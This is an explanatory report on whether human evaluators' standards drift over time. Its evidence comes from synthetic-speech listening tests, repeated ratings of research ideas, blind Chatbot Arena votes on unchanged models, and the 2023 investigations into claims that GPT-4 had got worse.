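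Researchers could measure how much anchoring contributes with an experiment like the one with the wheel of fortune. They would give forecasters the same history of scores, but first ask half whether next year's score will be above 10% and the other half whether it will be above 90%. Todd's comparison can't separate the causes because the forecasters were all looking back on the same recent history.

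## Repeated ratings of the same synthetic speech and research ideas

The most direct way to find out whether judges have changed is to have the same material rated again. A computer-generated sentence from 2013 is a sound file, so people today can hear exactly what listeners heard then. Written research ideas can also be preserved unchanged.

If the same synthetic speech or research idea gets a different rating in a second test, the cause must be the passage of time, the other items in the test, the way the test was run, or the judges, who are often different people. Most published re-tests changed more than one of these at once, so a fall in scores doesn't by itself show that people's standards rose over time.

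### Mean opinion scores and the Blizzard Challenge

Speech researchers have collected ratings in roughly the same form for decades. In a typical test, listeners hear one sentence at a time and give each an absolute rating on a five-point scale, for example from "very bad" (1) to "very good" (5). The average of these ratings is the mean opinion score (MOS).

Many of these ratings come from the Blizzard Challenge, which ran every year from 2005 to 2023 except 2022. *The Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023) explains that teams build synthetic voices from the same recordings, and the organisers put all the voices into one listening test. The review *Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* (2014) credits the challenge with documenting large improvements in its first ten years. Scores from the same year are fairly easy to compare because the voices shared a test, but a score of 3.5 in 2008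 and one of 3.5 in 2013 might describe voices of very different quality.

In *Stuck in the MOS pit*, Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) surveyed speech papers from 2021 and 2022 and found that most did not report the labels on the scale, the size of its steps or the instructions to listeners. Anyone who repeats such a test has to guess these details, and could mistake the effect of a different scale or different instructions for a change in the listeners.

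### Old voices in a test with new ones

Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, revisited the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. They took the best system of each older type of speech technology and added four modern neural systems. The older systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013, a drop equal to a quarter of the scale's range.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) report in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* that the three older systems in this re-test kept their order, but two that had differed significantly in 2013 no longer did. The better voices may have pushed the older systems' ratings closer together at the lower end of the scale.

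Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, cite the re-test as evidence that listeners' expectations shift over time. Nine years of better synthetic speech may have made listeners more demanding, but they also heard modern voices during the test. Someone who had never heard a modern synthetic voice before that day might have marked the old voices down just as much after hearing a few good ones.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by repeating the old test with the same systems, which shows the effect of time and new listeners, and then adding or removing systems, which shows the effect of the other systems in the test. Le Maguer, King and Harte went on to run four experiments that replicated and extended the 2013 challenge, published in 2024. According to a summary by their research centre, ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, the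 main finding is that scores depended on whether better and worse systems were in the test, so a MOS behaves more like a relative score than an absolute one.

### Narrowing the range on purpose

Cooper and Yamagishi had already run the largest re-test of this kind. In 2021 they had 304 listeners rate samples from 187 systems in a single test. The systems covered more than a decade of work and included some recordings of real people. Within each past challenge, the systems' new scores correlated strongly with their original ones.

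The 2023 study reused the same samples but changed which others they were rated alongside. It ran separate new tests on the best-rated half of the 187 systems and on roughly the best quarter, eighth and sixteenth. Each of the 200 new listeners heard only one of these groups.

| Systems in the test | Largest fall in a system's score since 2021 | Significant differences among the 11 best systems (out of 55 pairs) |
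|---|---|---|
| 187 (the 2021 test) | – | 2 |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 |

In the 2021 test, nobody gave a rating of 1 to any sample from the 11 best systems. When new listeners heard only those 11, they gave many ratings of 1. Cooper and Yamagishi call this range-equalizing bias, the tendency to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the samples, much as Parducci's range-frequency theory predicts. High ratings were still more common than low ones in the narrow tests, so listeners seem to have kept some sense of how good the voices were in general.

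The large falls in score were concentrated among the systems at the bottom of each new group. Several of the best voices held their scores or gained a little, and a professional audiobook reader gained 0.15 points in one test. This pattern helps to show that the new listeners weren't simply stricter than those in the earlier study, since stricter listeners would have marked down the best voices too.

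Selection could explain some of the falls, because a group chosen for its high scores will include a few systems whose first scores were high by chance. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect this happened with the system that fell by 1.28 points, which came last among the synthetic voices in both of the smallest tests. But each system had 304 ratings in 2021, so even with the widest spread a five-point scale allows, the standard error of its average would be about 0.11 points, far too small for chance alone to produce a fall of more than a point.

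Changing the other systems in a listening test can therefore lower a system's score by as much as the old Blizzard systems' scores fell between 2013 and 2022. Time may also have contributed to that drop, but the drop is not good evidence that it did.

Rankings stay fairly stable while scores drift when a test covers a wide range of quality, but the narrow tests show that they can change when the range is small. Among the 11 best systems, the correlation between the 2021 order and the new one was 0.83 when listeners heard 93 systems and 0.31 when they heard only 11. The systems that changed places had not differed significantly in 2021, so their original order may have been mostly due to chance.

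The other samples in a listening test can also change the order of two systems with similar scores. Lechler and Balić tested codecs, programs that compress speech, by playing each one beside a clean recording and a deliberately poor sample. When they replaced the poor sample with a better one, the codecs' scores fell, and two codecs, ESC and Stablecodec, swapped places. They had replicated the first result, and they could not fully explain the swap.

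### What "as natural as a human" means

Developers often use listening tests to support claims about how synthetic speech compares with human speech. According to *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), many speech systems have been presented as better than their predecessors or better than people. The original 2018 paper on Google's Tacotron 2 reported a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.53 and described the system's quality as "close to that of natural human speech". A 2020 study reported 4.20 for Tacotron 2, and a 2022 study reported 3.01.

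Cooper and Yamagishi, who collected those three figures, warn against comparing them directly. The tests used different listeners, sentences and training data, so listeners in the later studies did not rate the same sound files. Still, the figures show that a score of 4.53 means little unless readers know about the test that produced it. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide for people who review speech papers, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) say that researchers cannot meaningfully compare MOS values from separate tests. To compare a new voice with an old one, researchers should put both in the same test.

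Including a human recording in the same test helps, but the result still depends on which other systems are in the test. The 11 best "systems" in the 2021 test were five recordings of people and six synthetic voices, which makes 30 pairs of one human and one synthetic voice. Only two pairs of any kind among the 11 differed significantly, so at least 28 of the 30 did not. A developer could have announced that almost any of the six synthetic voices was statistically indistinguishable from a person.

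When listeners heard only those 11, the number of significant differences rose from 2 to 25. Some of these differences are to be expected between two synthetic voices or two human ones, but the voices were clearly less alike than they had appeared in the first test. The narrow test collected more ratings for each system (384 instead of 304), but that would account for only a small part of the increase.

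The scale adds to the problem because it stops at 5. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating synthetic speech, points out that scores bunch near the top as voices improve, which hides the differences between good systems. Lechler and Balić saw this with their high-quality codecs. When listeners rated one sample at a time on the five-point scale, they could not separate codecs with neighbouring scores, but tests that included a clean recording for comparison separated some of them.

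"No significant difference" is also weak evidence that two things are the same. Suppose a test finds that a human recording scores 0.1 points higher than a synthetic voice, with a margin of error of 0.3 either way. The difference is not significant, but the true gap could be as large as 0.4. Small or careless tests are more likely to produce this result, which makes it easier for developers who use them to claim human quality. Cooper and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a test was rigorous enough to find a difference before accepting such a claim.

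Synthetic speech has nevertheless improved. In the 2022 re-test, listeners still rated the modern systems below the human voice. *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (Bailly, André and colleagues, 2025) reported growing evidence that listeners who rate isolated sentences one at a time cannot tell current systems from human recordings. Closer comparisons of the same sentences still exposed weaknesses.

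Bailly and colleagues have a more basic objection to the phrase "human-level", which is that a recording of someone reading a sentence is only a stand-in for human speech. People in conversation adjust their timing and tone to the listener's reactions, which a recording can't do. A synthetic voice could match the recording perfectly and still be awkward in conversation. The recording in a listening test is a human baseline for reading single sentences aloud, so a tie with it is little evidence of anything else.

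### The same research idea, rated twice

Speech tests usually recruit new listeners each time, so they can't show whether any one person has changed. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, found that ratings vary with who is on the panel and with how each rater behaves over time. The usual margin of error is calculated from a single test and doesn't include either source of variation.

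*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* avoids the first problem by having the same people give ratings twice. A team at Duke University recruited 63 active researchers from six departments, including 21 faculty members. In each of two rounds, every participant rated the overall quality of seven short research ideas from 0 to 10. An AI system had written six of the ideas, and the seventh was a human idea taken from a recent paper close to the participant's field but written by someone else.

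The second round included the human idea again as a fixed reference. All the ideas followed the same template, and participants did not know that one would be repeated. The median gap between rounds was 23 days.

On average, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01, so the data are compatible with no change. The P value was 0.121, so if there were no real shift, a study like this would still find one at least as large about 12% of the time. Researchers normally call a result significant only if that figure is below 5%. When the team excluded extreme answers in various ways, the average rise varied between 0.31 and 0.48 points and the P value between 0.036 and 0.226, so the shift was significant under some of the rules and not others.

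Individual participants' ratings changed much more than the average rating did. The agreement between their two ratings was 0.586, where 1 means that everyone repeated their first rating exactly. The study's figures imply that the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, or five times the average shift. The team calculates that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their view of the idea had changed.

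These two results describe different things. The table shows four imaginary judges who rate the same item twice.

| | First ratings | Second ratings | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | +1 |
| Inconsistency | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6, 3, 8, 5 | 0 |

When judges are inconsistent, their errors tend to cancel out, so adding more judges makes the average more reliable. Adding judges doesn't correct drift, because everyone's ratings shift in the same direction. Drift is therefore the bigger problem for a company that compares this year's average rating with last year's. Inconsistency matters more to an author whose paper has only two reviewers, since that is too few for their errors to cancel out reliably.

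The Duke study found a lot of inconsistency but only weak evidence of drift, so its title claims more than the average shift supports. The paper treats the modest agreement between rounds as a sign of drift, but people whose opinions never changed would produce the same result if they were unsure how to express them as numbers. With individual changes this large, a study would need about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average shift of 0.44 points.

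Participants also rated each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and the team estimated how much each quality counted towards the overall rating. The team found no reliable change in these weights between rounds, and so no clear sign of what medical researchers call reprioritization.

If the small rise was real, its cause is unclear. It could be a contrast effect, because participants rated the human idea well above the AI ideas in both rounds, and by the second round they had read more AI ideas to compare it with. But the quality of the ideas shown just before the human idea did not reliably affect its rating.

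Familiarity with the survey might also have made participants more generous. To check, the team had a separate group of 24 people rate all seven ideas twice. Their ratings rose by 0.13 points on average, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. The team takes this as a sign that familiarity doesn't raise ratings, but the interval includes a rise of 0.44.

### An improvement that disappeared

The Duke team also tested whether human feedback could improve its AI system. The system had produced 100 ideas for each participant, and an AI evaluator picked six of them for the first round. The team then adjusted the evaluator to match the ratings from that round and had it pick six from the same 100 for the second round. The second selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first, which looks like a modest success.

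The repeated human idea had gained even more without changing at all. To correct for this, the team subtracted its gain from the gain of the AI ideas:

corrected gain = (A2 − A1) − (C2 − C1)

A1 and A2 are the average ratings of the AI ideas in the two rounds, and C1 and C2 are the ratings of the repeated idea. With the rounded averages, the result is 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15. The team did the subtraction separately for each participant and got an average of −0.156. After the correction, the ratings showed no sign that the second selection was better.

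The adjustment may still have worked, because the 95% confidence interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a true improvement of 0.29 is still possible. Most of this uncertainty seems to come from the repeated idea, because one person's change of mind about one idea is a very noisy measure of how that person's standard has moved. Several repeated ideas per participant would have given a better estimate, but the team used only one to avoid lengthening a 20-to-30-minute survey.

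The correction also assumes that the participants' standard shifted equally for human and AI ideas. If the true shift for AI ideas was closer to the 0.13 points in the group of 24, about half of the apparent gain would remain.

The two selections also overlapped, with an average of 2.78 of the six AI ideas appearing in both rounds. When the team left out the shared ideas, the raw gain rose to 0.57 points, but the correction reduced it to 0.12, which was again not significant.

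Even so, the repeated idea was worth including, because without it the team would have seen only the 0.29 points and could have credited them to the adjusted evaluator. Many developers improve AI systems by collecting ratings, adjusting the system and collecting ratings again, and they could make the same mistake.

### Criteria that change during grading

The Duke team told its participants which qualities to consider, but people who evaluate AI at work often have to decide this for themselves. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners do so. The usual task was to check the output of a language model that picked out the names of things mentioned in 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and used a tool that turned their criteria and grades into automatic checks.

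Shankar and colleagues noticed that people needed criteria to grade outputs but had to start grading to find out what their criteria were. They call the result "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun, such as "Nike". After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the extracted words were.

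An output with four proper nouns and one ordinary noun fails the first version of that rule but passes the second. If a developer graded all of one model's outputs before the change and all of another's after it, the second model could get better grades for identical work. Adding a criterion between the two rounds of grading would have the opposite effect. Criteria drift therefore has no fixed direction, unlike the steady rise in standards that adaptation-level theory predicts when AI improves.

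Consistent grades don't prove that a person's criteria have stayed the same. To match earlier grades, one participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was. This person would have looked like a stable judge on a re-test.

The study was small and lasted one session per person. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, but nobody re-graded a full set of outputs, so we can't tell how many grades would have changed. The study documents changes in the rules people apply, which may cause standard drift, but it doesn't measure the drift itself.

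Such changes can also be improvements. A participant who started by grading found rules that were missing from the model's instructions, and another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Someone who refused to revise the proper-noun rule would have graded consistently, but the grades would no longer have reflected what they wanted.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't settle all their criteria before seeing any outputs, and that replacing the model may change the criteria again. A new model makes new kinds of mistakes, which prompt evaluators to add rules they never applied to the old one. To compare the models fairly, evaluators would have to grade the old model's outputs again under the new rules, which is possible only if someone has kept those outputs.

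## Blind votes on chatbots that did not change

Chatbot Arena kept many older models in use beside newer ones, so the public kept judging them for months without knowing which model was which. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 of these blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. Over time, voters rejected both answers from the same pair of models more often. In 2024, though, voters who picked a winner still chose the stronger model about as often as before.

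### How the site turns votes into ratings

The research organisation LMSYS opened the site in April 2023. Visitors can ask both models further questions before voting for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site picks the two models and hides their names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the verdict. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is difficult to get so many people to grade by the same rules. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Arena, the company that now runs it, reports more than 82 million.

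To rank the models, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns wins and losses into ratings. If model A has rating RA and model B has rating RB, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger model a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it 91%. A computer finds the ratings that make the votes people cast as likely as possible. The formula can also compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should be 200 points above C and beat it 76% of the time.

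Adding 100 points to every rating changes none of these predictions, so the ratings show how models compare with one another but not whether any of them is good enough. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, like a tie, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves such votes out. Either way, a ranking can stay the same while voters become much less satisfied, so Chen and colleagues had to look at the votes themselves.

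### Following the same pair over time

They first sorted the 129 models on the site. They counted 106 as frozen: 33 dated releases, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 models with published weights. They excluded the other 23, such as gemini-pro, because the model behind the name could change. The frozen models formed 2,231 pairs, and for each vote on one of these pairs the researchers used the equation

chance of "both are bad" = p + β × months since May 2023

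Each pair has its own term p, which accounts for how good its two models are. The shared slope β is estimated only by comparing earlier and later votes on the same pair, so the remaining possible causes of a rise are changes in the voters, their questions or the site.

The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. That is a fast rise compared with the average share of "both are bad" votes over the whole period, which was 17.1%.

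A simpler count that doesn't use the equation shows the same pattern. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Some pairs share a model, so these aren't fourteen independent results.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Of all the votes, 92% date from 2024, and half compare pairs of chatbots that were on the site together for about two months or less. The estimate for the full period therefore combines many short, overlapping stretches. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

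### Steady preferences and a steady rejection rate

The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties hardly changed. Chen and colleagues then examined only votes that picked a winner, in pairs whose ratings differed by at least 20 points. The stronger model won 66.7% of these votes. Its share showed no trend in 2024. The confidence interval for the total change over the seven and a half months extends no more than 1.9 percentage points in either direction, while rejections rose by about 14 percentage points over the same period.

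Preferences were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May level, then settled 4 to 6 points below it from December. The slightly positive trend for the whole period doesn't show this fall because few votes date from 2023. Voters may have become less attentive during those months, or asked questions on which the models differed less. The evidence that standards rose while preferences held steady therefore holds only for 2024.

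Across the whole site, rejections were about as common in August 2024 (20.6% of all votes) as in May 2023 (19.4%). The models had improved greatly by then, with their average rating rising from 823 to 1,067. A model picked at random from the August 2024 battles should score about 78% against one picked at random from the May 2023 battles, counting a tie as half a win.

An invented example shows how rejections can rise for every pair and stay level overall.

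| | Weak pair rejected | Strong pair rejected | Votes on the weak pair | All votes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| Second year | 30% | 15% | 20% | 18% |

Voters reject each pair 50% more often in the second year than in the first, but most of them now see the strong pair. Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill because better models and higher standards cancel out.

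That comparison ends in August 2024, which is a little unusual. It had the highest rejection rate of any month on the site, and its data cover only two weeks. On 7 August, daily traffic rose from about 5,800 battles to 7,500, and rejections of frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points. If the extra votes alone caused the jump, their rejection rate must have been almost 40 points higher than that of the other votes. Ordinary newcomers seem unlikely to differ that much, and a standard that people build up over years shouldn't jump in a day. Organised voting or an unrecorded change to the site might explain the jump. Without that week, the rise is still 1.56 points a month.

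### Questions, servers and web pages

Chen and colleagues estimated the rise in 28 ways, mostly to test whether something other than the voters explained it. All 28 estimates were positive, and all but one were statistically significant. The table gives the most informative results.

| Votes included or adjustment made | Rise per month (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
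| Adjusted for the language, topic and difficulty of the question | 1.63 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Easy questions in English only | 1.30 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Frequently repeated questions only | 1.61 | −0.3 to 3.5 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases only | 1.41 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Models with published weights only | 2.12 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Only change between the 11 major edits to the voting page | 2.61 | 1.7 to 3.6 |
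| Only change between all 56 edits to the page | 1.03 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

The questions changed over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later. But rejections of frozen pairs rose within each of the seven most common languages, so the change in languages can't fully explain the increase. The difficulty labels are fairly reliable for comparisons over time, because LMSYS had one AI model label every question by the same written rules.

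But the log contains no text, and labels can miss what makes a question hard for a chatbot. Singh and colleagues suggest that an audience with many software developers may ask a lot of puzzles, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". That question looks easy and is short, but chatbots of the time often got it wrong. If such puzzles spread among users, rejections of unchanged models would rise even among questions labeled easy. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites research suggesting that ties on the site depend more on the question than on the models' ability, and the same could be true of rejections. Frequently repeated questions would be a good test, but they received too few votes for a clear answer.

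Chen and colleagues also calculated that, under the usual assumptions, unrecorded features of the questions would need 36 times as much influence as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. But this figure depends on how much of the variation in votes a perfect description of the questions could explain. The recorded features explain only 2%. If a perfect description could explain 23%, unrecorded features would need only as much influence as the recorded ones.

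A frozen model can also behave differently if the company running it changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. The researchers checked for such changes by tracking answer length in the 40 models for which they could measure it. Only eight passed their strict test of stability. For pairs of those eight, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, less than the overall rise. The difference could mean that changes in how companies ran the other models added to the overall rise, but the eight also differ from the rest in age and quality. Answer length would not reveal a change that made answers worse without changing their length.

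Edits to the voting page are the easiest explanation to dismiss. If a new layout had made people press "both are bad" more often, rejections should have jumped when the layout changed. Changes in rejections around the 11 major edits were no larger on average than those around 36 arbitrary dates, and the only two significant ones were falls. The edit dates come from the public record of the site's code, so the new pages may have gone live slightly later.

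### Returning voters and newcomers

To find out whether a changing audience explains the rise, Chen and colleagues compared voters with themselves and then looked separately at newcomers.

| Comparison | Votes | Rise per month (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same voter over time | 365,074 | 1.90 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| The same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart | 11,642 | 2.30 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
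| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 344,524 | 1.25 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

The first two rows are evidence that a changing audience is not the only cause, because if it were, each voter's own verdicts would show no trend. The second row is the stricter comparison, but it covers only 1,292 voters, so its estimate is less precise. Adjusting that estimate for the recorded features of the questions barely changes it (2.24).

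Newcomers had no earlier votes on record, so their harsher verdicts probably didn't come from experience on the site. They may have used better AI elsewhere, or they may have been harder to please than the first visitors. The log doesn't record how much AI anyone had used before, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

Each "voter" in this study is a network address, which the site uses to recognise returning visitors. Several people in an office can share an address, and one person can have different addresses at home and at work. Some "same voter" comparisons therefore compare different people, and some "newcomers" had voted before. Mixing people up at random wouldn't create a rise if neither individuals nor the audience had changed, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the rise came from changes in individuals and how much from changes in the audience.

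### The effect of one strong answer

The site chooses which models each voter sees, so the strength of the models in a voter's previous battle was largely a matter of chance. This allows an almost experimental test for a contrast effect. If seeing a strong model makes the next answers look worse, voters should reject more answers after seeing one.

Voters did not become harsher after seeing a stronger model. Each 100-point increase in the strength of the better model in the previous battle changed the chance of a rejection by −0.11 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.29 to 0.07. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter only with themselves, voters gave slightly milder verdicts after seeing a stronger model.

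Laboratory studies do find contrast within a single session. In Cooper and Yamagishi's speech tests, for example, good voices got more low ratings when listeners heard no bad ones. But those listeners heard many samples of the same kind in a row. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may return days later with an unrelated question, and a model's strength only roughly predicts the quality of the one answer they saw. People may also judge an answer more like the one they judged just before it, which would work against a contrast effect.

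Chen and colleagues had used adaptation-level theory to predict that there would be no immediate effect. From month to month, rejections of frozen pairs rose by 7.3 points for every 100-point rise in the average rating of the models on the site. By a rough calculation, if exposure to better models caused all of that rise and one battle adds at most 0.07 points, a single battle makes up less than 1% of a person's standard. The log has fewer than four votes per voter on average, so most people can't have acquired their standards on the site. The theory works only if they were learning from AI they used elsewhere.

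### Other explanations for harsher voters

Nobody has shown that better AI caused the harsher verdicts. The average rating of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line (its correlation with the date was 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well. That could include critical press coverage, more serious uses of chatbots or people's skill at finding chatbots' faults.

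Sudden improvements in AI could distinguish between these explanations, but the results are mixed. Rejections of frozen pairs fell by 1.3 points when a new leader, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, arrived in April 2024, but rose by 5.0 points when another, GPT-4o, arrived in May.

Voters may also have started to read more closely instead of demanding more, and a "both are bad" vote looks the same in either case. Chiang and colleagues, who founded the site, had graduate students judge a sample of battles again, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts. The students preferred GPT-4 Turbo to two weaker models in 82.5% to 89.4% of cases, while ordinary voters preferred it in 76.3% and 81.2%. Close reading seems to favour the stronger model, so if voters had become much more careful in 2024, the stronger model's share of wins should have risen. It didn't, which is weak evidence that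 voters were demanding more. The evidence is weak because a careful reader who finds errors in both answers may reject both, and that vote isn't counted in the share of wins.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would address both problems. Researchers would give some people strong AI and others weak AI for similar tasks, then have everyone rate the same saved pairs of answers. For each pair, people would choose the better answer and say whether each one was acceptable. The researchers could also include answers with known errors and see how many people noticed them, to tell whether people were demanding more or reading more closely.

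The results may not apply to the wider public either. Chiang and colleagues expected most of the site's users to be hobbyists and researchers who like to try the latest models. These users may raise their standards faster than someone who uses one chatbot for emails.

### Other criticisms of the rankings

Singh and colleagues criticised the site's rankings for different reasons. They found that the site let some companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models.

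Picking the best of several results inflates a model's rating even if the versions tested are identical. If a model's true rating is 1,200 and luck typically moves each measurement by 20 points, the best of ten measurements will average about 1,231. Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was well within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

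Arena replied that the effect is small, about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes come in. New votes do remove the part that comes from luck, but not a real advantage on the kinds of question Arena users ask, which may not help elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a test made from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly.

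These problems weaken the treadmill comparison. Some of the rise in average ratings may come from developers learning what Arena users like, so the models may have improved less in general than the 78% suggests. The problems don't explain why voters rejected frozen models more often, since a frozen model can't adjust to what voters like.

That figure also depends on using Bradley-Terry ratings to compare models that were mostly never matched against each other. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on a site where the typical task changed halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the ranking of all four, because its old results no longer fitted the new tasks. By April 2025, the real site had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models.

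The top position is especially sensitive to small changes in the ratings. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research by Huang and colleagues in which removing less than 0.3% of the ratings changed the first-placed model on most platforms. Chen and colleagues don't rely on which model came first, and their result for the stronger model's share hardly changed when they calculated the ratings in other ways.

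### Votes since August 2024

Chen and colleagues published their study in November 2026, and no independent replication has appeared yet. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026), a Polish newspaper report, summarised the study without comment from other researchers. The report also said that users no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones, but the 2024 votes show the opposite.

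Later figures from the site suggest that the treadmill did not last. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (AI Engineer, 2026), Arena's Peter Gostev looked at battles between the 25 best models of each period. Voters rejected both answers in about 17 to 20% of these battles until the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. The share fell to about 12% after the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, and to about 9% by early 2026. For expert questions about software, it fell from 23.5% in spring 2024 to 13%.

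These figures don't contradict the earlier rise, because the models being compared kept changing. Standards may have stopped rising, or they may have kept rising while the models improved faster. Gostev thinks expectations rose and that people now ask harder questions.

To find out, researchers would have to follow unchanged pairs of chatbots again, and some of the data they would need is available. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced the release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, with their full text and any "both are bad" votes. At the earlier pace, the rate of such votes for an unchanged pair would have risen by five or six points over those months. The text would also let researchers compare verdicts on identical questions, which Chen and colleagues could not do.

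But in the middle of that period, the site introduced a new design that let voters continue a conversation with two new models after each vote. About 30% of the votes come from these later rounds. The released data identify each session but not the voter, so we can't tell whether the same people became harsher.

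## Complaints that a chatbot got worse, checked against investigations

Researchers could look for changes in Chatbot Arena's voters because many of the models stayed the same. But most people use AI through products such as ChatGPT, which their makers change often, sometimes without notice. When users complain that such a product has got worse, they may have found a real fault, or they may be noticing flaws they used to overlook. Several of these complaints have been investigated since 2023.

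### GPT-4 in 2023

By July 2023, users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had been complaining for weeks. Business Insider reported that some called it "lazier" and "dumber". VentureBeat quoted a paying subscriber who said it had gone from "a great assistant sous-chef to dishwasher".

Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, answered on 13 July, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." Welinder hypothesized that people start to notice problems they had missed when they use a system more heavily. But he also said in the same message that each new version was smarter than the last, which confirmed that the product had been changing. He asked for examples and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, attributed one to a bug.

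*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | March | June | What was different in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | It answered without working through the steps |
| Write code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | It put formatting marks around the code |
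| The same code with the extra text removed | 52% | 70% | More of the code was correct |
| Give an answer to opinion questions | 97.6% | 22.1% | It often declined to give an opinion |
| Answer questions that need several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% | It probably kept better to the format the search software required |
| Answer medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% | About 12% of its answers had changed |

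The product had clearly changed, getting better in some ways and worse in others. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

Many readers nevertheless took the study as proof that GPT-4 had declined. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay on the study's first version, objected that they were confusing capability with behaviour. A capability is something a model can do with the right prompt, while behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. Models get their capabilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat, but companies often adjust behaviour afterwards through cheaper training. The code results fit this distinction, because the June version wrote more correct programs but failed the test by wrapping them in formatting marks.

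The prime numbers are a harder case. The first version of the study asked only about primes, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100%. The essay added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". It concluded that both were guessing.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composites of their own, and the March version still scored 84%. A model that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%, because half the numbers were prime. The disagreement probably comes from differences between the two sets of composites. The essay used only products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, whereas more than half of all composites in the range are even. The March version could apparently identify the easy ones. When the researchers asked for only a yes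 or no, it scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of its lead came from writing out the steps. A prompt that got the June version to write out the steps again would have shown whether it could still do the task.

None of this establishes what users had noticed. The researchers tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, which programmers use, but many of the complaints were about ChatGPT, where OpenAI regularly adjusted how the model worked. Some complaints may also have predated the June version. The programmer Simon Willison thought it more likely that people were seeing more flaws because the novelty had worn off, but he also complained that OpenAI published no proper release notes (Willison, 2023). Nobody in this dispute tested whether users' standards had risen.

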